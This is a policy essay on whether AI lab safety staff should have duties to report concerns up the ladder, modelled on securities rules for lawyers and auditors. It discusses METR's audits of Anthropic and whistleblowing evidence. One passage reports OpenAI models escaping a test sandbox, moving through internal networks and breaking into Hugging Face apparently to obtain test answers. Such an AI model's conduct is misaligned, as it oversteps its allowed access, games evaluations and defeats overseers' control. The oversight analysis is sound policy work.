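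WorldCom's internal auditors succeeded without that much independence, but Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can capture an internal audit team. He also acknowledges that the team's value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practices. He thinks such a team could also receive whistleblowers' reports. An evaluator might find it easier to approach an internal auditor who asks about missing tests every quarter than a director they have never met.

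### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 offers the best view so far of what an outside audit of a frontier developer might look like. METR assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the public version omits nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

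That autumn METR published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. The terms of the two reviews were quite different:

| | Review of 20 October | Review of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models pursuing aims their developer did not intend | AI doing AI research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
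| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

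The November review dealt with a more specific disagreement. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in its private report, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

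This is a good example of what an outsider can add. The public sentence was true if the speed-up was 1.97, so Part 205 would not have required a lawyer to report it, and employees who knew the figure might have thought the wording a matter of taste. METR could compare the two versions without first suspecting a violation. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so METR's review may not have prompted the statement.

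The public could check very little of METR's work, however. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up too. That is a poor reason to keep the evidence from a regulator that can protect secrets, though it may be a sound reason to keep it from competitors. No law required anyone to send the evidence to a regulator.

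According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had at least secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This works a little like a noisy withdrawal, because readers can learn that important evidence exists even though they cannot see it.

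### Would METR pass an accountant's test?

The SEC's independence rules do not apply to AI evaluators, but they are a useful checklist.

METR does well on financial independence. It is a non-profit that has been funded mainly by donations, and it has said in the past that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free model access and computing credits. In October 2026 Anthropic also gave a METR team office space and company hardware, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. That is a small benefit compared with the audit fees of a large accounting firm. But donations will probably not pay for annual audits of every large developer, and the auditors hired under the accord or the Illinois law will mostly work for a fee. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of having the audited company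 pay and to the alternatives.

METR depends on Anthropic for access much more than an accounting firm depends on a listed company. A listed company must have a financial audit, but no law yet requires Anthropic to give METR access, so the company could end the arrangement after a harsh review with few legal consequences. For an evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing what others cannot, losing access could be as damaging as losing a large client is for an accounting firm. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to open their records to an auditor, but a developer will still be able to choose a different auditor the following year.

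Outside evaluators' access has improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes questions about whether people working so closely with a company can still oversee it independently. The SEC worries about auditors who act as their client's employees mainly because they may end up making the client's decisions. Reading the same files as employees is different, and an auditor who could not do that would be much easier to mislead.

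Anthropic could veto publication of the October review, so the review would not appear independent. A reasonable reader who knew about the veto would wonder whether METR had softened anything, even though the published text is fairly severe. Even when a company lets one review through, readers can't tell how many others it has stopped. The November terms were better because Anthropic could not hide that it had made redactions.

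An outside auditor can end up checking its own work. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, the type of safety framework Anthropic uses. METR now reviews whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in such a policy. The conflict is mild because METR did not write the threshold, but METR might be slower to conclude that the whole approach is mistaken than a reviewer that had no part in developing it.

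People move fairly freely among AI labs, the non-profits that evaluate them and government institutes. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, used to work at OpenAI. AI evaluation has no field-wide cooling-off rule like the one for accountants. A strict ban would shrink the already small pool of qualified evaluators, many of whom learned to judge a lab's work at another lab. A narrower rule could keep evaluators from reviewing a company in which they hold shares, or where they worked or applied for a job in the past year.

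### What auditors are not shown

The most serious objection to relying on auditors is that they see only what staff show them. Andersen audited WorldCom while people in several finance groups knew or suspected that the accounting entries were false. METR's October review rested entirely on a document that Anthropic had written. Even an evaluator with full access to the company's systems cannot read every transcript. When Anthropic used software to scan 481 million of them, the software flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, so a reviewer would still need some idea of where to start.

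Companies can also hide information deliberately. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids officers and directors from misleading their company's auditor about the accounts, but that rule covers only financial audits. An AI audit law would need a similar ban that also covers the managers who decide which test records the auditor receives.

The fourth break-in at Anthropic partly answers this objection. Anthropic's staff found it because they had to prepare material for METR. People check their files more carefully when they know an outsider will read them. This helps catch honest oversights, but a manager who wanted to hide a result would leave it out.

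A duty on staff to report up could give the auditor what it lacks. If the law gave the auditor every report and reply made under the illustrative rule, the auditor could see that the safety officer's answer about the missing trial had ignored the evidence, even without knowing any biology. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time, and these reports would be such records.

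The audit could help the staff in return. A safety officer who knows that an outsider will read the replies has more reason to write good ones. An auditor could also interview evaluators chosen at random, so that someone who mentioned the missing trial would not stand out as the complainant. The interviews might also help explain why a reporting channel is empty. Illinois already does part of this by combining the annual audit with an anonymous staff channel and letting covered employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

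Staff might still leave difficult matters to the auditor once they know one is coming. The law would have to make clear that an audit does not replace staff reports, because an auditor who arrives in 2028 cannot correct a system card before a launch on 15 April 2027.

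## Have the duties made lawyers and auditors report?

Adding staff reports to outside audits helps only if staff who have a duty to report do so. There is little evidence on whether lawyers and auditors do, although Section 10A has bound auditors since 1996 and Part 205 has bound lawyers since August 2003. The SEC seems never to have charged a lawyer under Part 205, and it receives about five Section 10A reports a year. Both duties exist largely to produce reports that stay inside companies, and nobody counts those.

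### No cases under Part 205

In March 2022 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, told securities lawyers that in nearly 20 years the SEC had "never brought a single case finding a violation" of the up-the-ladder rule (*Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance*, 2022). She added that a rule nobody enforces "may fairly be said to be no rule at all". Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had come into regular use over the same period. Thousands of executives had certified their companies' filings, and some had had to return pay.

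That June, three lawyers at the firm Cadwalader went slightly further, writing in *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* that the agency had never brought a case even alleging a violation (Halper, Hogan and Magid, 2022). After 23 years, there still appears to have been no such case.

One explanation is that lawyers obey the rule. Lee knew of some who had reported up, sometimes prompting an internal investigation, but called this evidence anecdotal. Outsiders rarely learn of a report that works, because the company fixes the problem, legal confidentiality covers the conversation, and nobody has a reason to announce it.

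Some lawyers probably didn't comply, though. Lee's notes quote John Coffee, who pointed out in 2012 that the SEC had charged nobody under Part 205 despite two large scandals in which some lawyers clearly knew what executives were doing. One was the backdating of stock options, in which companies pretended to have granted options on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. The SEC did sue the former general counsels of Apple, McAfee, Monster Worldwide and Comverse Technology over backdating, but for taking part in the schemes rather than for failing to report them. Much of the backdating also took place before Part 205 took effect, so the example is a little weaker than Coffee suggests.

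The nearest thing to a Part 205 case is the SEC's 2004 settlement with John Isselmann, general counsel of the equipment maker Electro Scientific Industries. Isselmann had legal advice undermining an accounting entry that had turned a quarterly loss into a profit. He eventually exposed the wrongdoing inside the company, but SEC staff thought he had waited too long. A trade publication headlined its report *SEC Brings First “Up-The-Ladder” Case* (2004), but noted that the conduct dated from December 2002, before the SEC adopted Part 205. The agency therefore had to use an older theory, that Isselmann's silence helped cause the company's violation.

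The SEC still had other rules to use against lawyers who kept quiet. In June 2022 it settled with Ronald Prague, the former general counsel of the software company Synchronoss. According to Practising Law Institute training slides (PLI, 2022), Prague said nothing about one transaction and gave misleading information about another. The SEC found that he had misled the auditors and helped cause false books and filings. He paid $25,000 and accepted a suspension, with a right to apply for reinstatement after 18 months. The case shows lawyers that misleading auditors is risky, but it shows less clearly that silence alone carries any risk.

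Part 205 is also difficult to enforce. To show that a lawyer failed to report, the SEC would need to know what the lawyer had learned and whom the lawyer had told, and most of that is confidential legal advice. Halper and colleagues doubt that the SEC could evaluate such advice without intruding on confidentiality, unless the client waived it. There may also be no written report, because the SEC dropped its proposal to require one. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that lawyers report up, since there would probably be none even if half of them kept quiet.

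Lee wanted the SEC to write further standards for lawyers, including duties to investigate warning signs and to keep records supporting their advice. Halper and colleagues questioned whether the agency still could, since Congress had given it 180 days to make rules, which ended in January 2003. They also noted that no other commissioner had taken up the idea.

Enforcement has become less likely since then. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement staff in the past two years. The agency has also chosen to focus more on fraud and less on technical violations, and Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, blames that choice for a drastic fall in enforcement. An agency with those priorities seems unlikely to bring a first case against a lawyer who failed to report a fraud but took no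 part in it.

### The committees that few companies created

Very few companies have made reporting easier by setting up a qualified legal compliance committee, which takes over the job of judging the company's response. The SEC's *Reports of Evidence of Material Violations* (2024) estimated that 346 of the 11,484 issuers subject to Part 205, about 3%, had such a committee or would set one up. PRIA's *SEC Renews Lawyer Violation Reporting Mandate* (2025) reports that the SEC repeated both numbers in its February 2025 notice.

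The estimate is rough. The agency based it on filings from January 2021 to September 2024 that referred to the issuer's committee, so it would miss a company that had a committee but never mentioned it. The total also includes 3,254 investment companies, such as mutual funds. But even if all 346 committees belonged to the 8,230 ordinary operating companies, only about 4% of those companies would have one.

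Companies decide whether to create the committee, but it mainly benefits lawyers. Companies had much less to gain from one after the SEC shelved its noisy-withdrawal proposal, which would have exempted lawyers who used such a committee. They may also have expected too few reports to justify the directors' time.

In the same notice, the SEC estimated how much paperwork Part 205 creates. It assumed that reporting violations to senior officers and directors creates none, because such reporting is among the "usual and customary" activities of lawyers who serve companies well. If so, the duty has changed little, since good lawyers would have reported anyway. The notice includes no count of reports, and if the assumption is wrong, the SEC does not know how much reporting the rule has produced.

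### Auditors' five reports a year

The evidence on Section 10A is better because some of the reports go to the government. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated for Congress, published two counts of these reports, in *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000) and *Securities Exchange Act* (2003). The SEC has since published averages.

| Period | Reports to the SEC | Reports a year |
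|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to 14 December 1999 | 6 | about 1.5 |
| 15 December 1999 to 15 May 2003 | 23 | about 7 |
| The first 29 years altogether | about 145, judging by the average | about 5 |

The last line comes from the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission “Rule 10A-1”* (2025). The SEC's earlier *Supporting Statement*, which covered the first 15 years, also gave an average of about five reports a year, so the rate has hardly changed. That is roughly one report a year for every 1,650 operating companies. A requirement must produce at least ten reports a year to count legally as a "collection of information", so this one does not, and the SEC let its official approval lapse in 2021.

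Representative John Dingell, who had asked for GAO's second count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter kept by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. He complained that the 1995 law containing Section 10A had also made it harder for defrauded investors to hold accountants responsible. If auditors reported almost nothing, the law had left investors worse off.

The accountants' professional body gave GAO a more positive explanation. It thought that in most cases managers or directors deal with an illegal act once the auditor tells them, often with lawyers' help, so the SEC never needs to be told. The SEC agrees that the duty gives auditors "additional leverage" over managers. A good escalation rule should work this way, because the threat of the last step makes the earlier steps effective. However, neither body had counted the illegal acts that companies corrected after a warning,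 which would show whether the threat works.

Most of the reports that did arrive were useful. By May 2003 auditors or companies had reported on 29 issuers, and SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every one. The SEC had brought actions against eight of the companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, some because the company had gone out of business or had very few assets, and others because the company had fixed the problem after talking to the agency. About four in ten of the 19 finished cases therefore ended in an enforcement action. This high rate suggests that auditors were not sending in weak reports to protect themselves, though it may also mean that they waited until the evidence was overwhelming.

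Some auditors did not report. In 2000 the SEC told GAO of seven more cases in which Section 10A might have required a report. The SEC decided that four did not require one, and it was still pursuing enforcement in the other three. If auditors should have reported all three, they had missed a third of the reports then due, counting only the cases the SEC had noticed.

On 31 October 2000, the SEC brought its first actions against auditors for failing to report, and by May 2003 it had brought seven. Five of the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the agency. Reports rose from fewer than two a year to about seven over much the same period. It is unclear whether the enforcement caused the increase, because these were also the years of Enron and WorldCom, when auditors had many other reasons to be nervous and more fraud was coming to light.

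Auditors now face less risk of SEC enforcement. According to *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*, the SEC announced 17 enforcement actions against auditors in 2023 and seven in 2024, and there was a "cessation" of actions against audit firms in 2025. Most of the earlier actions were probably unrelated to Section 10A, but an auditor deciding whether to upset a client is likely to notice how active the SEC is in general.

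Some indirect evidence suggests that auditors respond to warnings before outsiders hear of them. Gladys Lee and Bo Qin, of the University of Melbourne, studied companies whose employees had complained to a regulator. These companies paid higher audit fees whether or not the complaint had substance, and their auditors were more likely to criticise their internal controls if it did. This suggests that the auditors were already involved while the complaint was still internal. Companies whose auditors did more work that year were also less likely to have to correct their accounts later. This evidence does not involve Section 10A reports, but it supports the idea that a worried employee and an alert auditor are more useful together.

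### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases mostly from shareholder lawsuits and identified the person or organisation that first exposed each one.

In about a third of the cases, the company itself exposed the fraud. Among the rest, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed more than the auditors. Section 10A was in force for nearly the whole period, so auditors had a duty to report, and they also had better access to the accounts than any journalist. Their 10% is a poor result, though the comparison is a little unfair because an auditor who catches a false entry early and persuades the company to remove it keeps the case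 out of the sample.

The study can't show much about lawyers, for the same reason. A lawyer's report goes to the company's own officers and directors, so a successful one would either leave no trace or look like the company correcting itself. Most of the frauds in the study also came before Part 205.

Employees seemed more likely to reveal fraud when they could be paid for it. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the size of the gap suggests that employees elsewhere often knew about fraud and didn't report it.

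In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's clients all had to hire new auditors in 2002, and the new auditors, regulators and the press had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them indicates how much usually stays hidden. They concluded that only about one fraud in three comes to light in normal times, and that roughly 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any given year.

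That would mean hundreds of frauds in progress at once, compared with about five Section 10A reports. Many of these frauds would not trigger a report, because the auditor never found them or the company corrected them. Even so, the accountants' explanation cannot account for the whole gap unless companies are much more willing to cooperate with their auditors than with anyone else. More likely, auditors miss most of the fraud, and a duty to report does not help them find it. Safety staff are more likely to have seen the evidence, since they often produce it themselves.

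### Companies with lawyers near the top

Researchers cannot observe lawyers' reports, so they have studied whether companies behave differently when a lawyer holds a senior position. The results are mixed.

*Executive Lawyers: Gatekeepers or Strategic Officers?* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2016) compares companies that brought lawyers into their top management with similar companies that did not. The companies that did had about half as many compliance breaches afterwards and about a third fewer monitoring failures. The lawyers may not account for all of the difference, because a company that hires a senior lawyer may have already decided to behave better.

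Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor (2011) came closer to testing a specific power when they studied executives' trades in their own companies' shares. Many companies forbid these trades at certain times, and some also require the general counsel to approve each trade. Where approval was required, executives made substantially smaller profits and their trades predicted the company's future results less well, which suggests that they were exploiting less inside information. These lawyers could stop a trade by refusing to approve it, but a duty to report up does not give lawyers that kind of power.

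High pay may make lawyers less willing to report. Justin Hopkins, Edward Maydew and Mohan Venkatachalam (2015) compared general counsels' pay with the quality of their companies' accounts. Companies with highly paid general counsels tended to have more aggressive accounting, but the lawyers seemed to keep them from breaking accounting rules. This is roughly what one would expect of well-paid lawyers who want to keep both their jobs and their licences. Safety staff with large shareholdings might behave similarly, stopping clear violations of a safety framework but deciding unclear cases in the company's favour.

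Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) obtained records of well over a million internal reports from a firm that runs whistleblowing hotlines for about a thousand American companies. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. A high count is therefore not the sign of unusual misconduct that directors tend to fear. But well-run companies may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits. The study shows that internal reports can be useful, but because employees made these reports by choice, it doesn't show that a duty to report would produce more of them.

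### Promises and conduct

Only experiments have compared duties directly with other incentives. In surveys by Feldman and Lobel, employees read about misconduct at an imagined employer under one of several legal regimes, then predicted what they and their colleagues would do. When they found the misconduct seriously wrong, a plain duty to report worked about as well as a large reward, and a small reward could be worse than none, perhaps because it made a moral choice look like a transaction for little money. When the misconduct bothered them less, money mattered more.

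This is fairly encouraging for a duty on safety staff, many of whom took the job because they worry about the dangers of AI. A duty may work less well when the problem is an omission from a system card that nobody finds shocking. Participants also expected money to influence other people more than themselves, so their answers may overstate how much they would act on principle.

An experiment by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) shows how much people can overestimate their willingness to report misconduct. A researcher asked students in Amsterdam to write a message persuading their friends to join a study that sounded plainly harmful. The students could comply, refuse, or report the researcher to an ethics committee by leaving a form in a box. When the psychologists described this situation to a separate group of students, nearly two-thirds said they would report the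 researcher. Of the 149 students who faced the choice, fewer than one in ten did. These students had no legal duty to report, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to such a duty. But it does mean that a survey in which most employees say they would obey one is weak evidence that they would.

Laboratory games with real money avoid part of this problem, because players pay for their choices. In Schmolke and Utikal's game, even a command to report with no fine attached had some effect. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that rewards helped too. They also let outsiders express approval or disapproval of players who reported, which encouraged reporting when the outsiders understood the harm the misconduct caused and discouraged it when they did not. An evaluator who reports a worrying but obscure test result may also be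 judged by people who do not understand the potential harm, even inside the company.

Players in these games also know that misconduct has occurred, while the evaluator has to decide whether leaving out a trial is misconduct.

### General Motors' lawyers

Unlike the numbers, official inquiries can trace a piece of information from person to person and show how people who had the evidence came to do so little with it. They are a biased sample, though, because nobody holds an inquiry into a report that worked.

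Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated the General Motors ignition switch for the company's board and published his report in June 2014. His law firm had often worked for GM, so he was not fully independent, but he had access to millions of documents and interviewed more than 230 people. The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine and disable the airbags.

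GM's lawyers saw a pattern in the lawsuits, and in July 2011 they met the engineers and asked them to investigate why airbags were failing. The investigation made little progress for more than two years. In April 2013 an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt, showed that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. This explained why GM's engineers had been confused about which cars were affected. That summer an outside law firm warned GM's lawyers that a jury might award punitive damages in the Melton case.

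The lawyers settled with the family in September for about $5 million. The recall began in February 2014, and Michael Millikin, the general counsel, said he had not known about the defect until that month. His staff could settle claims of that size without him, so the system for handling lawsuits worked as designed without alerting senior management to the defect. Valukas described a habit that employees called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. GM dismissed 15 people, several of them lawyers.

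The GM case is a poor test of Part 205, though it is often told as a failure of up-the-ladder reporting. Lawyers who defend crash claims do not normally advise on securities filings, so the rule probably did not bind most of them. Rule 1.13 requires actual knowledge of a violation, and people who treated each crash as a separate claim may never have put that knowledge together. The inquiry does show that lawyers can raise a concern with the people responsible for fixing it and then wait far too long for an answer. Under fixed deadlines like those in the illustrative rule, GM's lawyers would have had to take the concern above the engineers sometime in August 2011.

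### The Post Office's lawyers

The British Post Office scandal is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because it concerned faults in a complex computer system that few people understood. Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu, sometimes wrongly showed money missing from local post offices. More than 900 people who ran or worked in these branches were convicted of theft, false accounting or similar crimes, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office itself brought. A public inquiry under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, heard years of evidence about who knew what.

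In this case a lawyer did put the problem in writing. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had known about faults in Horizon and had not told the courts. Clarke concluded that the Post Office could no longer use the engineer as a witness and had failed in its duties as a prosecutor. The next month he wrote a second advice, after hearing that someone had ordered the shredding of minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults.

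The advice reached the Post Office's in-house lawyers, but directors later told the inquiry that nobody had shown it to them. Susan Crichton, the general counsel, went to a board meeting that July expecting to discuss Horizon, but she waited outside the room while Paula Vennells, the chief executive, spoke to the directors instead. Vennells afterwards wrote in a note that Crichton had possibly put her integrity as a lawyer above the interests of the business. Crichton left the company within months.

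The people whose convictions might have been unsafe waited much longer. Lawyers for those appealing did not obtain Clarke's advice until November 2020, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021.

Part 205 did not apply to the Post Office, which the British government owns. Under a similar rule, Clarke would have had to decide whether the company's response was adequate and, if it was not, take the advice past the general counsel to the directors, who say they never saw it. But the Post Office stopped using the witness and agreed to a review of past prosecutions, so a reasonable lawyer might well have accepted the response in the autumn of 2013. Clarke's own firm carried out the review, so it was checking cases it had prosecuted.

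## What would trigger the duty and who could enforce it

Simon Clarke could name the duty that the Post Office had broken. Prosecutors in England must disclose evidence that may help the defence, so his advice did not depend on predicting what Horizon would do next. A researcher who thinks a new model could help someone make a biological weapon often cannot point to a broken duty. The company may have obeyed every law, the people in danger may have no connection with it, and the harm may never happen.

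Part 205 and Section 10A deal with likely breaches of law, and they exist mostly to protect companies and their investors. The evidence usually concerns something that has already happened, and a court can eventually decide who was right. By contrast, if a safety researcher estimates a 2% risk of disaster and a year passes without one, nobody learns whether the estimate was sound. Directors also have less reason to act on such a report, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on outsiders, whereas fraud tends to hurt the company in the end.

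### When lawyers may speak to prevent a death

The exception in Model Rule 1.6 for preventing reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm applies even if no one has broken the law. The Oregon State Bar quotes the American Bar Association's example, in which a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a "present and substantial risk" that someone who drinks the water will contract a life-threatening or debilitating disease.

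"Reasonably certain" is therefore a little less strict than it sounds, because the lawyer need not know who will fall ill or when. Every state has some version of the rule, according to Flatt's *Disclosing the Danger*. Most of the argument is about when a lawyer *may* disclose, but some states require it. In Illinois, a lawyer "shall" reveal the information, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, and North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) also requires disclosure.

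An AI agent that had broken into a hospital's computers and was interfering with treatment would probably meet this standard. A worrying test result fits much less well, because a model's advice would kill people only if someone decided to build a weapon, got past the company's filter and succeeded at the laboratory work. The waste, by contrast, is already in the water, and people will drink it unless someone warns them. Flatt argues that the rule could cover even greenhouse gas emissions, whose victims are spread across the world, but presents this as a novel reading.

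The exception also lets a lawyer report to people outside the client, which is a good reason to keep it narrow. A report to the company's own directors discloses far less, so weaker evidence can reasonably trigger a duty to report up.

### A breach of the law

The most familiar trigger for a duty to report would be a likely violation of law, as in Part 205. Directors and courts understand legal violations, and a company cannot easily dismiss one as a difference of opinion. But few laws yet cover the dangers that safety staff look for.

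The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed how much can fall outside a legal trigger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked their test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to find the test answers.

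SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to California, because nobody had died or been hurt. The governor's officials agreed that the incident had not triggered the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

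An OpenAI employee who watched the break-in would have had an excellent reason to tell the directors. But if only a violation of the law triggered the duty, that employee would first have had to decide whether a company breaks the law when its software does something that would be a crime for a person. Europe's rules would have made this easier. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

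### A breach of the company's own framework

SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework binding, so a law could require staff to report any breach of that framework. Safety staff know their company's framework much better than they know statutes, and some of them helped write it.

Outsiders have already tried to use this part of the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to keep its safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had put the model in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project had to rely on what OpenAI had published, while the staff who prepared the launch could have checked which safeguards were in place.

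This trigger's weakness is that the company writes it. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. A duty to report breaches would give companies another reason to replace "we will test" with "we may test".

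### A serious danger

Staff could instead be required to report danger itself, whether or not it violates the law or the framework. One possible threshold is SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
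- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

LawAI describes some odd gaps in this definition. A risk of 49 deaths seems not to qualify, and hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out, however large. By contrast, New York's ordinary whistleblower law covers a danger of significant harm to even one person.

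The definition sets no minimum probability, and in a duty that would cause more trouble than these gaps. LawAI worries that employees who cannot calculate the harm will be afraid to use their right to report. Under a duty, an employee who kept quiet could nearly always claim that 50 deaths had seemed far-fetched, and after a disaster a regulator could just as easily claim that the danger had been obvious.

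Any threshold will be somewhat imprecise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. A count of deaths may be the wrong measure for safety staff, because the people who run a test are experts on the test, not on how many people an attacker might kill.

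### One unclear result

Suppose an evaluator gives 60 beginners a biological planning task. Thirty are allowed to use a new model with its filter switched on, and nine of them produce a workable plan. The other 30 have only a search engine, and five succeed. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 18% of the time. The manager calls the result negative and keeps the launch date.

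| Trigger | What the evaluator must decide | Is there a duty to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of law | Whether releasing the model, or calling the result negative, is illegal | Probably not. SB 53 does not forbid the release, and it excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. |
| Breach of framework | Whether the company has broken a promise | Yes, if it promised to repeat unclear tests before a launch. No, if it promised only to consider the results. |
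| Serious danger | Whether a gap of four people shows a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Unclear, because SB 53 does not say how likely the harm must be. |

The obvious response to this result is to repeat the trial with more people. The framework trigger leads to a repeat if the framework is well written; otherwise, only the danger trigger could help. A law could use both triggers but make the danger trigger easier to apply, perhaps by requiring a report of any result that a competent evaluator would want repeated or explained before release. Part 205 similarly relies on the judgement of a competent lawyer, but evaluators do not yet have an agreed standard of competence.

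### False alarms and missed dangers

Any trigger based on danger must also specify how much evidence requires a report. A higher threshold means fewer reports of harmless results, but more missed dangers. In an example with invented numbers, safety staff at one developer see 1,000 worrying results a year, of which ten reveal a serious danger and 990 are harmless. With a low threshold, staff report nine of the dangers and 30% of the harmless results. With a middle threshold, they report seven dangers and 5% of the harmless results. With a high threshold, they report three dangers and 1% of the harmless results.

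| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangers reported | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Real dangers missed | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| False alarms | 297 | 50 | 10 |
| Total reports | 306 | 57 | 13 |
| Reading time for each director, at 20 minutes a report | 102 hours | 19 hours | 4 hours 20 minutes |

The low threshold looks best only if reading time is ignored. Only one in 34 of its 306 reports concerns a real danger, and reading them all would take about two-thirds of the 150 hours that the average director spent on the job in 2001. Directors with 20 hours to spare could read 60 of the reports and would find about two of the real dangers, assuming they cannot tell in advance which reports matter. They would find three under the high threshold and seven under the middle one.

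A high threshold is still dangerous, because it leaves seven of the ten dangers unreported however diligent the directors are. The best threshold also depends on how common real dangers are, which nobody knows for any developer. If 100 of the 1,000 results were serious, one in four reports under the low threshold would concern a real danger, and directors would have much more reason to make time for the reports.

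A company can do better by using a low threshold for reports to its safety officer and a higher one for reports to the directors, much as Painter proposed for lawyers. If the officer investigates all 306 reports and passes on eight real dangers and 30 false alarms, each director has less than 13 hours of reading. But if the officer wrongly dismissed half of the nine real dangers, the directors would see only four or five. An outside auditor could guard against this by checking a sample of the dismissed reports.

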